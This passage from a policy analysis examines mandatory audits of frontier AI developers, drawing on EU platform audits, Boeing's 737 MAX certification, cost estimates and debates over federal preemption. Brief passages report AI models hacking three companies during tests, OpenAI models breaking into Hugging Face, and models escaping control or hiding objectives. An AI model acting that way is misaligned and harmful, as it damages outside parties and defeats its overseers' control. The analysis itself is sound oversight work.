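| Individual duties rated positive | 72% | 79% |
| Individual duties rated positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual duties rated negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions look much worse than the individual ratings because one failed duty is generally enough to make the overall opinion negative. If a service has 50 duties and a 6 percent chance of failing each, independently of the others, it has a 95 percent chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.94^50). Readers therefore can't tell from an overall "negative" whether a platform made a small mistake or ignored a serious danger. An Illinois auditor who has to say whether a developer "substantially complied" can at least overlook trivial lapses.

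The more serious criticism concerns the benchmarks. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY mostly copied the text of the law as its standard for Facebook and used Meta's definitions of unclear terms. EY had agreed with Meta not to give opinions on legal interpretation. For example, the DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Meta's lowest threshold was seven violations in a year, which led to a 24-hour block. EY could check whether Meta applied this rule, but it never said whether the rule was strict enough.

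EY also declined to give any assurance about the design or operation of YouTube's algorithms, and KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements about other platforms. Those algorithms decide what people see, so they probably needed auditing most.

Auditors can argue in their defence that the law is vague and new, and that a court may disagree with an accounting firm that invents its own interpretation. Holznagel accepts that auditors would reach different interpretations, but thinks this would help everyone work out what the law requires. Auditors' interpretations already differ, though they don't say so. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms' audits on a rule about influencers' advertisements, and found that the auditors understood the rule differently but judged every platform compliant.

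Auditors also avoided the subjects that mattered most to the regulator, the European Commission. Their industry group advised them to withhold an opinion, in many cases, on duties that the Commission was already investigating, because it might have evidence they hadn't seen. EY skipped 14 provisions for Facebook for this reason. Holznagel finds no legal basis for this practice, and the reasoning is odd, since an auditor can always say what her own evidence shows.

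FTI ignored the advice and gave X negative opinions on its management of systemic risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations and then replaced FTI with another firm, BDO, which withheld its opinion on the duties under investigation. KPMG reports that X didn't get a negative rating on any individual duty in 2025. Some of the general improvement in the ratings may be real, but X's case shows that a company can get better ratings by changing its auditor.

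The audits seem to have contributed little to the fines. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* reports that by December 2026 the Commission had fined three companies: X (€120 million), the Chinese online shop Temu (€200 million) and its rival AliExpress (€550 million). The Commission bases its decisions on its own findings, and KPMG traces the Commission's investigations to companies' answers to requests for information. X's fine concerned transparency, not the failures in risk management that FTI had criticised. Temu hadn't published an audit report by December 2025. AliExpress was fined for failing to assess and reduce the risk of illegal products, and its first auditor had declined to give an opinion on those duties.

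To build the AliExpress case, the Commission ran its own tests of the site. Mondaq's *DSA Risk Assessment Failures* reports that it found too few moderators and illegal listings that stayed up for weeks after being flagged. The Commission also demanded a plan to fix the problems, and AliExpress faces further penalties that grow over time if it doesn't comply with the resulting decision.

An investigation also led Meta to promise that users could reach its tool for reporting illegal content in two clicks, instead of 11 to 20. The Commission made that promise binding on November 30, 2026 (The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*). EY's first audit of Facebook had skipped parts of the rule on reporting tools because the Commission was investigating them.

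Meta's own yearly risk assessments apparently achieved less. The Commission said on December 3 that Meta had named scam ads as a risk in each of its first four assessments, but that the risk had stayed about the same. Meta rejects these preliminary findings and says it removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026).

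Illinois's audit is weak in the same way as the EU's, since the developer writes the framework that the auditor applies. Auditors might also follow their European counterparts in declining to assess anything under investigation. The FTC is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and an auditor in 2028 could cite a similar inquiry to avoid giving an opinion on the year's most important incident. Legislators should state that an investigation doesn't excuse an auditor from giving an opinion.

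A disclosure rule could also make it more embarrassing for AI developers to replace a critical auditor. When a US public company changes its financial auditor, it has to disclose any recent disagreements with the former auditor, who has to say publicly whether it agrees with the company's account. An equivalent rule for AI developers would cost very little.

### Boeing and delegated aircraft certification

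Airlines can't fly a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that its design is safe. For decades the FAA has delegated many of the checks to engineers employed by the manufacturer. The FAA used to appoint these engineers itself, and they reported directly to it. Under a system the FAA adopted in 2005, the manufacturer chooses them and they work under its managers. At Boeing about 1,500 employees had this role, and an FAA office of a few dozen people supervised them.

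This was first-party review with government authority, not a third-party audit, but it matters for AI because AI companies also employ most of the experts in their field. There were good reasons to delegate. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than anyone, the FAA couldn't have hired enough people to replace them, and American airlines had become extremely safe as the FAA delegated more work.

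The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set it off on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 157.

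Several failures in the checking process contributed:

- Boeing first designed MCAS to move part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees in a rare high-speed manoeuvre. It later raised this to 2.5 degrees and extended MCAS to low speeds, but important FAA staff didn't learn of the change.
- Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its own pilots took more than ten and called the result catastrophic. Investigators for a committee of the House of Representatives found that some of the employees acting for the FAA knew about this and didn't tell the agency.
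- The FAA gave away more of the work as the project went on. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that it had initially delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing, and 79 of 91 by November 2016.
- In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the employees acting for the FAA who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

Boeing also had a commercial reason to play down MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the new model. A Boeing pilot persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

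Delegation explains only part of the failure. After the first crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash happened about three months after the estimate.

Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each new employee a manufacturer chooses to act on the FAA's behalf. Before delegating work on a critical design feature, the FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will respond. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information and can be fined up to $1 million for each knowing violation. Managers who interfere with employees acting for the FAA can be fined personally.

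The main penalty came from prosecutors. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion to avoid a trial. Most of this was compensation, and the criminal fine was only $243.6 million, less than a day of Boeing's 2018 revenue. The fine equalled what Boeing had estimated it would save by avoiding simulator training. The 20-month grounding of the aircraft cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, about 80 times the fine.

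The reform and the fine didn't solve the problem. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the bolts needed to hold the panel in place. The FAA then audited the production line, and Boeing failed 33 of 89 checks. Prosecutors said Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement, but in 2025 they reached a new $1.1 billion agreement that again let the company avoid a conviction.

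In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing a further $3.1 million, about 25 minutes of the company's revenue, for hundreds of violations. In one case, the FAA said, a Boeing employee had pressured a colleague, who was acting for the FAA, to approve a 737 MAX that the colleague had found didn't meet the standards. Congress had passed the 2020 Act partly to stop this kind of pressure.

The FAA had more influence over production. After the panel blew out, it stopped Boeing from building more than 38 of the aircraft a month. It kept the limit until October 2025, when its inspectors were satisfied that Boeing could safely build 42 a month. Boeing lost sales every month the limit stayed in place, so it had a continuing reason to satisfy the inspectors.

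AI laws could borrow the duty to disclose. For example, if an assessor examined a model's monitoring while its agents could only read files, the developer should have to tell her, without being asked, when it lets them send payments. Boeing should likewise have told the FAA that MCAS had become four times as powerful.

### Why some mandates changed conduct

These cases aren't experiments, and each company had several reasons to act as it did. Still, companies mostly changed their conduct when an authority checked the facts itself and could impose serious consequences for refusal. The Commission did this with Meta, and the FAA did it on Boeing's production line. This pattern also fits the Gujarat case, where repeated measurements made auditors more honest, and the Volkswagen case, where road tests exposed the cheating.

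The mandates mostly produced paperwork when companies could decide whether the law applied to them, what it meant, or whether anyone would see a bad result. In practice, New York's employers could decide whether they were covered and whether anyone saw a bad result, while Europe's platforms could mostly decide what the law meant. A clear numerical standard didn't help much without enforcement, since New York's auditors calculated the 0.8 ratio but no one had to act on it.

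Because frontier AI has few developers, a regulator with ten competent staff could read every audit report and repeat part of each audit, whereas New York's agency would have to deal with thousands of employers using hiring software. But companies in a small industry can become hard to punish. The United States has only one maker of large airliners, and officials know that ruining it would hurt airlines, workers and the armed forces. They may come to see a leading AI developer the same way. A limit on one model or one use, like the FAA's limit on one aircraft, would be easier to impose than a penalty that threatened the whole company.

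AI products also change much faster than aircraft. Boeing took more than five years to develop and certify the 737 MAX, and the FAA's understanding of MCAS still became outdated. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings lapse when conditions change, which requires someone to define those conditions in advance. A law could require a new review whenever agents gain a new kind of access or a developer reduces its monitoring, without waiting for the next audit.

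The hardest difference to overcome is that AI has no settled test. Aircraft engineers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and they have decades of data on engines, sensors and pilots. AI auditing lacks standard tools and metrics of this kind (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025, *Can AI be Auditable?*). Even in aviation, the test failed when Boeing used a wrong assumption about how quickly pilots would react. AI assessors will have to rely on many more assumptions, such as how often people will respond to a monitoring alert at three in the morning. They can test that assumption by sending a false alert and timing the response.

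## Costs, shortage of auditors and unintended effects

Six weeks before Illinois enacted its audit requirement, the technology trade association NetChoice (2026) told state legislators that the requirement would be impossible to meet. Companies would have to hire auditors who didn't exist to apply standards nobody had written, and the state could fine them up to $3 million if they failed. NetChoice predicted that the audits would be "theater" and would take money from research, including safety research.

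### What an audit costs

Neither NetChoice nor Guha and colleagues, in their 2024 critique, gave a figure for the cost. To illustrate the scale, suppose a compliance audit takes 20 specialists six months, each specialist costs $600,000 a year, and lawyers and computing add $4 million. The audit would cost $10 million. That is 2 percent of annual revenue for a developer just above the Illinois threshold of $500 million, and 0.02 percent for a developer with $50 billion in revenue.

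This leaves out the time the developer's staff would spend finding records and answering questions, and regulators have badly underestimated such costs before. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act made American companies report on their internal financial controls. The SEC expected this to cost an average of $91,000 a company, not counting auditors' fees. A survey of 217 companies found an average total cost of $4.36 million in the first year, though it fell later. If a frontier audit cost five times the invented budget, it would equal a tenth of the smallest covered developer's revenue.

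A $10 million audit pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 1 in 100,000. This suggests that cost alone is a weak objection to auditing the largest developers, though it doesn't prove that audits are worth the money, because no one can measure a change that small.

### Trade secrets and private records

In June 2026, NetChoice praised most of the Great American AI Act, the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime" and to data sharing that could expose "trade secrets and private records". The worry about trade secrets is reasonable, because an audit firm that worked for three rival labs would know secrets about each that are valuable to the others, and its staff might later take jobs at any of them.

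Financial auditors have a similar problem because they see competitors' unpublished results. The AI laws let developers impose confidentiality rules and keep files on their own premises. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the safety group Alliance for Secure AI Action, said in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that relying on outside verifiers would be less risky than not relying on them.

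Private records are harder to protect, because the logs of real use that an auditor needs may contain customers' messages. Guha and colleagues describe a similar conflict in audits for bias, where a company that keeps little data to protect privacy leaves the auditor less to examine. Auditors could start with logs of the developer's internal agents, which should contain less private information about outsiders.

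Outside testing can also cause direct harm. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. A "misunderstanding" with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Illinois doesn't license its auditors, so no official will check in advance whether they can contain a dangerous test.

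### Who could do the work

Very few outside organisations have examined a frontier developer from the inside. METR has done so at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Redwood Research at OpenAI. Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute have tested models, which is only part of an audit. The big accounting firms know how to audit an organisation, but in the EU's platform audits they avoided judging the most important algorithms. There are perhaps half a dozen plausible auditors, and none has yet done an audit under a frontier-AI law.

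The specialists also depend on the industry. Even METR, which takes no payment, has needed each company's permission to look inside. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the FRONTIER Act, expects former AI company engineers to help staff the new verifiers, alongside people from insurers and government institutes. These engineers would know where to look, but many would probably still own shares in their former company, so the rules should make them sell those shares or stay off that company's audit.

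Suppose eight developers each need a compliance audit of the size budgeted above, and five of them each also need a permanent team of 30 for the FRONTIER Act's adequacy assessments. The audits would take 80 person-years and the assessments 150, so together they would need about 230 specialists. An accounting firm could hire that many graduates in a season, but few people know how to search a model for hidden objectives, and the AI companies can outbid any auditor for them. The government would also struggle to hire them, since fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs go to work for it, according to figures that Guha and colleagues cite.

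The FRONTIER Act orders yearly reports from the Government Accountability Office because it is uncertain whether a market for licensed verifiers will develop. PolicyRisk notes that the office's job would include monitoring the market's capacity. Adequacy assessments can't start without a licensed verifier, so Congress would need to know if the market wasn't developing.

Illinois's audit duty begins in January 2028 whether or not there are enough auditors. NetChoice wanted the state to study the market first and start the audits only once the necessary standards and auditors existed. But an open-ended delay would give developers a reason not to help auditors get started. It would be better to keep the date and excuse any developer that could prove it had tried and failed to hire a qualified auditor.

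King thinks competition will produce good verifiers, because no developer will want one that is slow, incompetent or expensive. But a thorough audit is usually slower and more expensive than a superficial one, so developers with these preferences could choose the less thorough verifiers.

### The 2024 feasibility critique

Guha and colleagues make a more careful argument than NetChoice. They ask whether anyone has the technical methods and institutions to carry out a proposed rule. They also explain that a rule people can follow may still fail, either because it doesn't reduce the harm it targets or because it damages something else people value.

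Guha and colleagues present discouraging evidence on standards. American agencies began researching automated fingerprint matching in 1967 and published a first standard in 1986, but officials didn't start taking all ten fingerprints at US airports until 2008. International committees have worked on AI standards since 2017. Without clear standards, even honest inspectors disagree. In one study they cite, health inspectors who saw identical conditions disagreed 60 percent of the time about whether to report a major violation. Training and peer review made inspectors more consistent.

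The history of accounting weakens the case for delaying compulsory audits until standards exist. American regulators made audits compulsory for public companies after the 1929 crash, and the first body to set accounting standards followed only in 1938–39. Compulsory audits presumably gave accountants a reason to agree on standards.

The laws and bills of 2026 answer some of the critique:

| Objection in 2024 | Response in 2026 | What remains |
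|---|---|---|
| Experts don't agree on how to measure broad goals | Illinois has auditors check the developer's own framework | The framework may be weak, and adequacy assessors still face the problem |
| Auditing every update would discourage quick fixes | Illinois audits are yearly, and FRONTIER Act verifiers would report early only if a favourable finding no longer held | A yearly report may soon be out of date |
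| The government couldn't audit so many systems | The laws cover a few developers, and private auditors do the work | Officials still need experts to understand the reports |
| Auditors may not be independent | Pay can't depend on findings, and California will register auditors | Developers still choose their auditors |
| Small companies would bear the heaviest burden | Revenue and spending thresholds exempt them | Costs are heavy for a developer just above a threshold |

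The harder objection is that an audit may target the wrong thing. In a 2023 exercise at MIT, students without scientific training used chatbots for an hour and got the names of four potential pandemic pathogens, along with DNA suppliers that were unlikely to screen orders. Guha and colleagues found much the same pointers on Wikipedia, and suggested that investigating laboratories might prevent more harm than regulating models. Models are far more capable now, so the Wikipedia comparison is out of date, but the advice about laboratories still makes sense because screening DNA orders helps wherever the customer got the instructions.

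The objection is weaker for models that escape control. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the danger arose inside OpenAI's own systems, which an auditor would examine.

Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a shorter version of the researchers' argument, recommends third-party audits with government oversight, because the government could then verify companies' claims without hiring a huge staff.

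### How a weak rule can lower safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show that a safety rule can make products less safe even if everyone obeys it. A "generalist" company builds a general-purpose AI model, and a "specialist" adapts it for a use such as medical screening. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or both. After the companies agree on how to share the revenue, the generalist builds in some safety, and the specialist then decides how much to add.

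In the simplest version, customers pay for safety, so revenue rises with the final safety level, and each company's costs rise with the square of what it adds. Let g be the safety the generalist builds in and s the final level. If the companies split the revenue equally, their profits are

generalist: s/2 − g²

specialist: s/2 − (s − g)²

With no rule, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety, so the final level is 0.5. Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.4, which is below the current level. The generalist can now build in no safety and leave the specialist to reach 0.4 alone. The specialist goes along with this because it still makes a small profit. The generalist's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.2, while the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

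Without the rule, the generalist couldn't do this. If it built in nothing, the specialist would stop at 0.25, and the generalist's profit would fall to 0.125.

| Rule | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Specialist must reach 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
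| Generalist must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the companies split revenue equally, a minimum safety level between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist makes the product less safe. A lower minimum has no effect. A minimum of 0.5 or more can't reduce safety, because the specialist may not sell anything less safe than before, but it lets the generalist reduce the specialist's profit. If the minimum is too high, nobody releases a product. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any division of revenue that gives both companies a share, some weak rule will reduce safety.

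Regulating both companies can double the final safety level and raise both companies' profits. They wouldn't achieve this on their own, because each pays the full cost of its extra effort but receives only half of the extra revenue. Each would therefore like to do less itself after the other has promised to do more, and the rule prevents that.

The model assumes that customers can see how safe a product is and will pay for safety, and that everyone follows the rules. Most victims of a catastrophe would not be customers, so the generalist may have little reason to invest in preventing one even before any rule is imposed. The result is therefore more relevant to ordinary product safety than to the disasters that frontier laws address.

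Illinois and the FRONTIER Act also regulate the upstream developer, so they don't create this problem. New York City's hiring law comes closer to creating it, because it puts the audit duty on employers and not on the vendors who build the software. There is a different danger in Tsoy's model, where an audit of the upstream provider led businesses to do less safety training of their own. That doesn't happen in the simple version here, because the value of extra safety to the specialist doesn't depend on how safe the model already is.

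### False assurance from a clean report

HireVue, which sells hiring software, announced that the software had passed a civil rights audit. Guha and colleagues say the company appears to have severely limited what the auditor examined, and people who wanted to read the audit had to sign a nondisclosure agreement. A job applicant would have learned very little about the software from the announcement.

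A misleading pass can be worse than no audit if it leads people to skip their own checks. The weak test described earlier lowered the chance that a model was dangerously misaligned from 5 percent to about 4.5 percent. Suppose a hospital's own trial would catch half of the misaligned models. Without an audit, the hospital runs the trial and has a 2.5 percent chance of adopting a misaligned model. If it skips the trial because the model passed its audit, the chance is 4.5 percent. If it reads the audit report and still runs the trial, the chance is about 2.2 percent.

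Developers may also do the visible paperwork but too little to prevent harm, which Burnat and Davidson (2026) call "proxy compliance" in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*. In their worked example, the chance of harm is 60 percent if an AI vendor does nothing. The vendor produces just enough documentation to satisfy its customers. Because switching vendors is expensive, the customers gain little from monitoring and rarely find evidence of problems. The vendor reduces the chance of harm only to 37 percent.

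Making it easier to switch lowers the figure to 27 percent, and adding strong independent audits lowers it to zero. The zero depends on very generous assumptions that the auditor adds as much to the vendor's risk of punishment as certain detection would, and that the vendor can't limit what the auditor finds. If the developer chooses the auditor and redacts the report, the audit may be closer to a paperwork requirement than to the audit in the model.

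Auditors could reduce false assurance by stating beside their main conclusion what they didn't test. The Illinois report has to describe the auditor's methods, but a hospital manager may read only the developer's summary.

### Incumbents, open models and China

NetChoice argued that compliance costs would hurt start-ups more than large companies. The usual answer is that the laws exempt start-ups. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, quotes Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, as saying it would cover only the "handful of companies" building the most powerful models.

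Exempting developers below a threshold mostly addresses the concern about small companies, but a growing developer will still face the full cost when it crosses the threshold, and its larger rivals may have already booked the few good auditors. The largest companies will probably also have the most influence on standards, since sending one engineer to standards meetings can cost over $300,000 a year, according to an estimate that Guha and colleagues cite. Their strongest warnings about market power are about licensing, though, and an audit doesn't stop a new company from selling its model.

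The FRONTIER Act favours newcomers in one respect. King points out that a research company could spend well over $10 billion and still escape the strictest duties because it had no revenue. He would apply those duties to any company that met either the revenue test or the spending test.

Audits are harder to apply to open-weight models. Once anyone can download the weights, the developer can't monitor or withdraw most copies, so it can't credibly promise to do either in its framework. Most of the useful auditing has to happen before release. Guha and colleagues also warn that licensing could restrict the open access that helps outsiders find flaws. An expensive audit might have a similar but milder effect if it led a developer to keep its weights private.

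A foreign developer that only publishes weights online may have no business in Illinois that the state could fine. An American cloud company could then offer an unaudited foreign model next to audited domestic ones. The state could require large cloud companies to tell customers which models have been audited. This would cost little and wouldn't ban unaudited models.

Some critics fear that regulation will help China. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer argued that a confusing patchwork of state policies would be like America shooting itself in the foot just as the race was starting. The audits themselves are unlikely to help China. A company that barely meets the FRONTIER Act's "very large" test spends about $3.3 billion a year on AI, so a $10 million audit would add 0.3 percent to its spending, and the company could release models while the auditor worked.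 An auditor might also find a security hole that a foreign spy could use to steal the model's weights.

The lack of a settled procedure can also be disruptive. In June 2026 the administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to remove public access to two models, then rescinded them at the end of the month (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The fear about China is a stronger objection to the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, because one order could stop a leading American model for 45 days while foreign rivals carried on.

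### Whether Congress should override state audits

Congress could preempt state audit laws, replacing them with a single national rule. Earlier attempts to limit state AI laws were much broader. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on many state AI rules from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws that "impose undue burdens" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*).

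The draft Great American AI Act would have blocked state laws aimed specifically at AI model development for three years, including laws already in effect. The Future of Privacy Forum concluded that it would probably affect the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois most. The Washington Examiner reported that the draft wouldn't override the Illinois law, but the Forum's reading fits the wording better.

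More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the provision. According to King, the sponsors then narrowed it, so that the July version of the FRONTIER Act would override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. In their November summary, the sponsors went further in the states' favour, saying that stronger state laws would survive.

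Supporters of preemption argue that developers shouldn't have to satisfy dozens of governments. Thierer counted more than 1,000 AI bills pending across the country. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), published by the venture capital firm a16z, argues that some state AI bills may violate the Constitution because the costs they impose outside the state outweigh the local benefits. The Supreme Court has been reluctant to strike down laws for that reason. In 2023 it upheld a California law on pork even though out-of-state farmers would bear most of the cost.

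Illinois is the only state so far to require audits, and it also accepts compliance with an equivalent federal law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should implement and publish safety frameworks. Duplication is not yet a real problem for audits, but it could become one if many states each required their own.

Opponents fear that a weak national rule would prevent stronger ones. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said the draft's rules would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce them. The draft let state attorneys general sue, but the federal government could freeze a state's case by filing its own. An administration could have used that power to protect a developer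 it didn't want punished.

In Laufer and colleagues' model, a weak rule that applies only to businesses that use AI can backfire. The White House framework would leave AI mostly to regulators of particular industries, such as health or finance. If Congress overrode state duties for developers without creating strong federal ones, most of the remaining rules would fall on the businesses that use AI.

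A federal minimum with one shared audit would avoid most of the duplication. States could ask for extra checks, which the same auditor could do during the same visit. Developers would still face several enforcers, as they already do under consumer-protection law.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic support audits

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, backed the FRONTIER Act's independent assessments at a meeting with lawmakers in September. CBS News reports that OpenAI had never before supported a federal mandate for outside review. Lehane also wants Congress to set national safety requirements and the leading developers to write industry standards together. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed mandatory third-party testing in June, in response to an executive order that made federal review of new models voluntary.

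Both companies say that advanced AI is dangerous enough to need rules, and they may well mean it. They also have commercial reasons to support them. A careful developer gains if its rivals have to spend as much on safety as it does, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that companies may ask for regulation because it makes everyone keep their promises. After the export controls in June, Anthropic also had good reason to prefer a fixed procedure to sudden orders. A favourable audit may also help a developer in court.

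Critics suspect that companies want rules they can control. Two union presidents, Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers and Sara Nelson of the Association of Flight Attendants-CWA, called the June draft a "giveaway to the AI industry". The suspicion has a precedent in New York City, whose audit law turned out to be easy to avoid. According to Guha and colleagues, Pymetrics, another seller of hiring software, worked with a political consulting firm to get that law passed after paying for an audit in which it framed the auditors' questions.

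Joseph Miller, founder of the campaign group PauseAI UK, told CBS News he thinks AI companies probably won't take strong enough measures unless the government makes them. That is an argument for a mandate whatever the companies' motives are.

The companies' positions on the details are better evidence of their motives than their general support. Anthropic's proposal for government money or pooled funding counts in its favour because it would make auditors less dependent on companies like itself. OpenAI supports assessments under a bill that would let it choose the assessor, but it hasn't endorsed the rest of the bill, including the emergency power to suspend a model.
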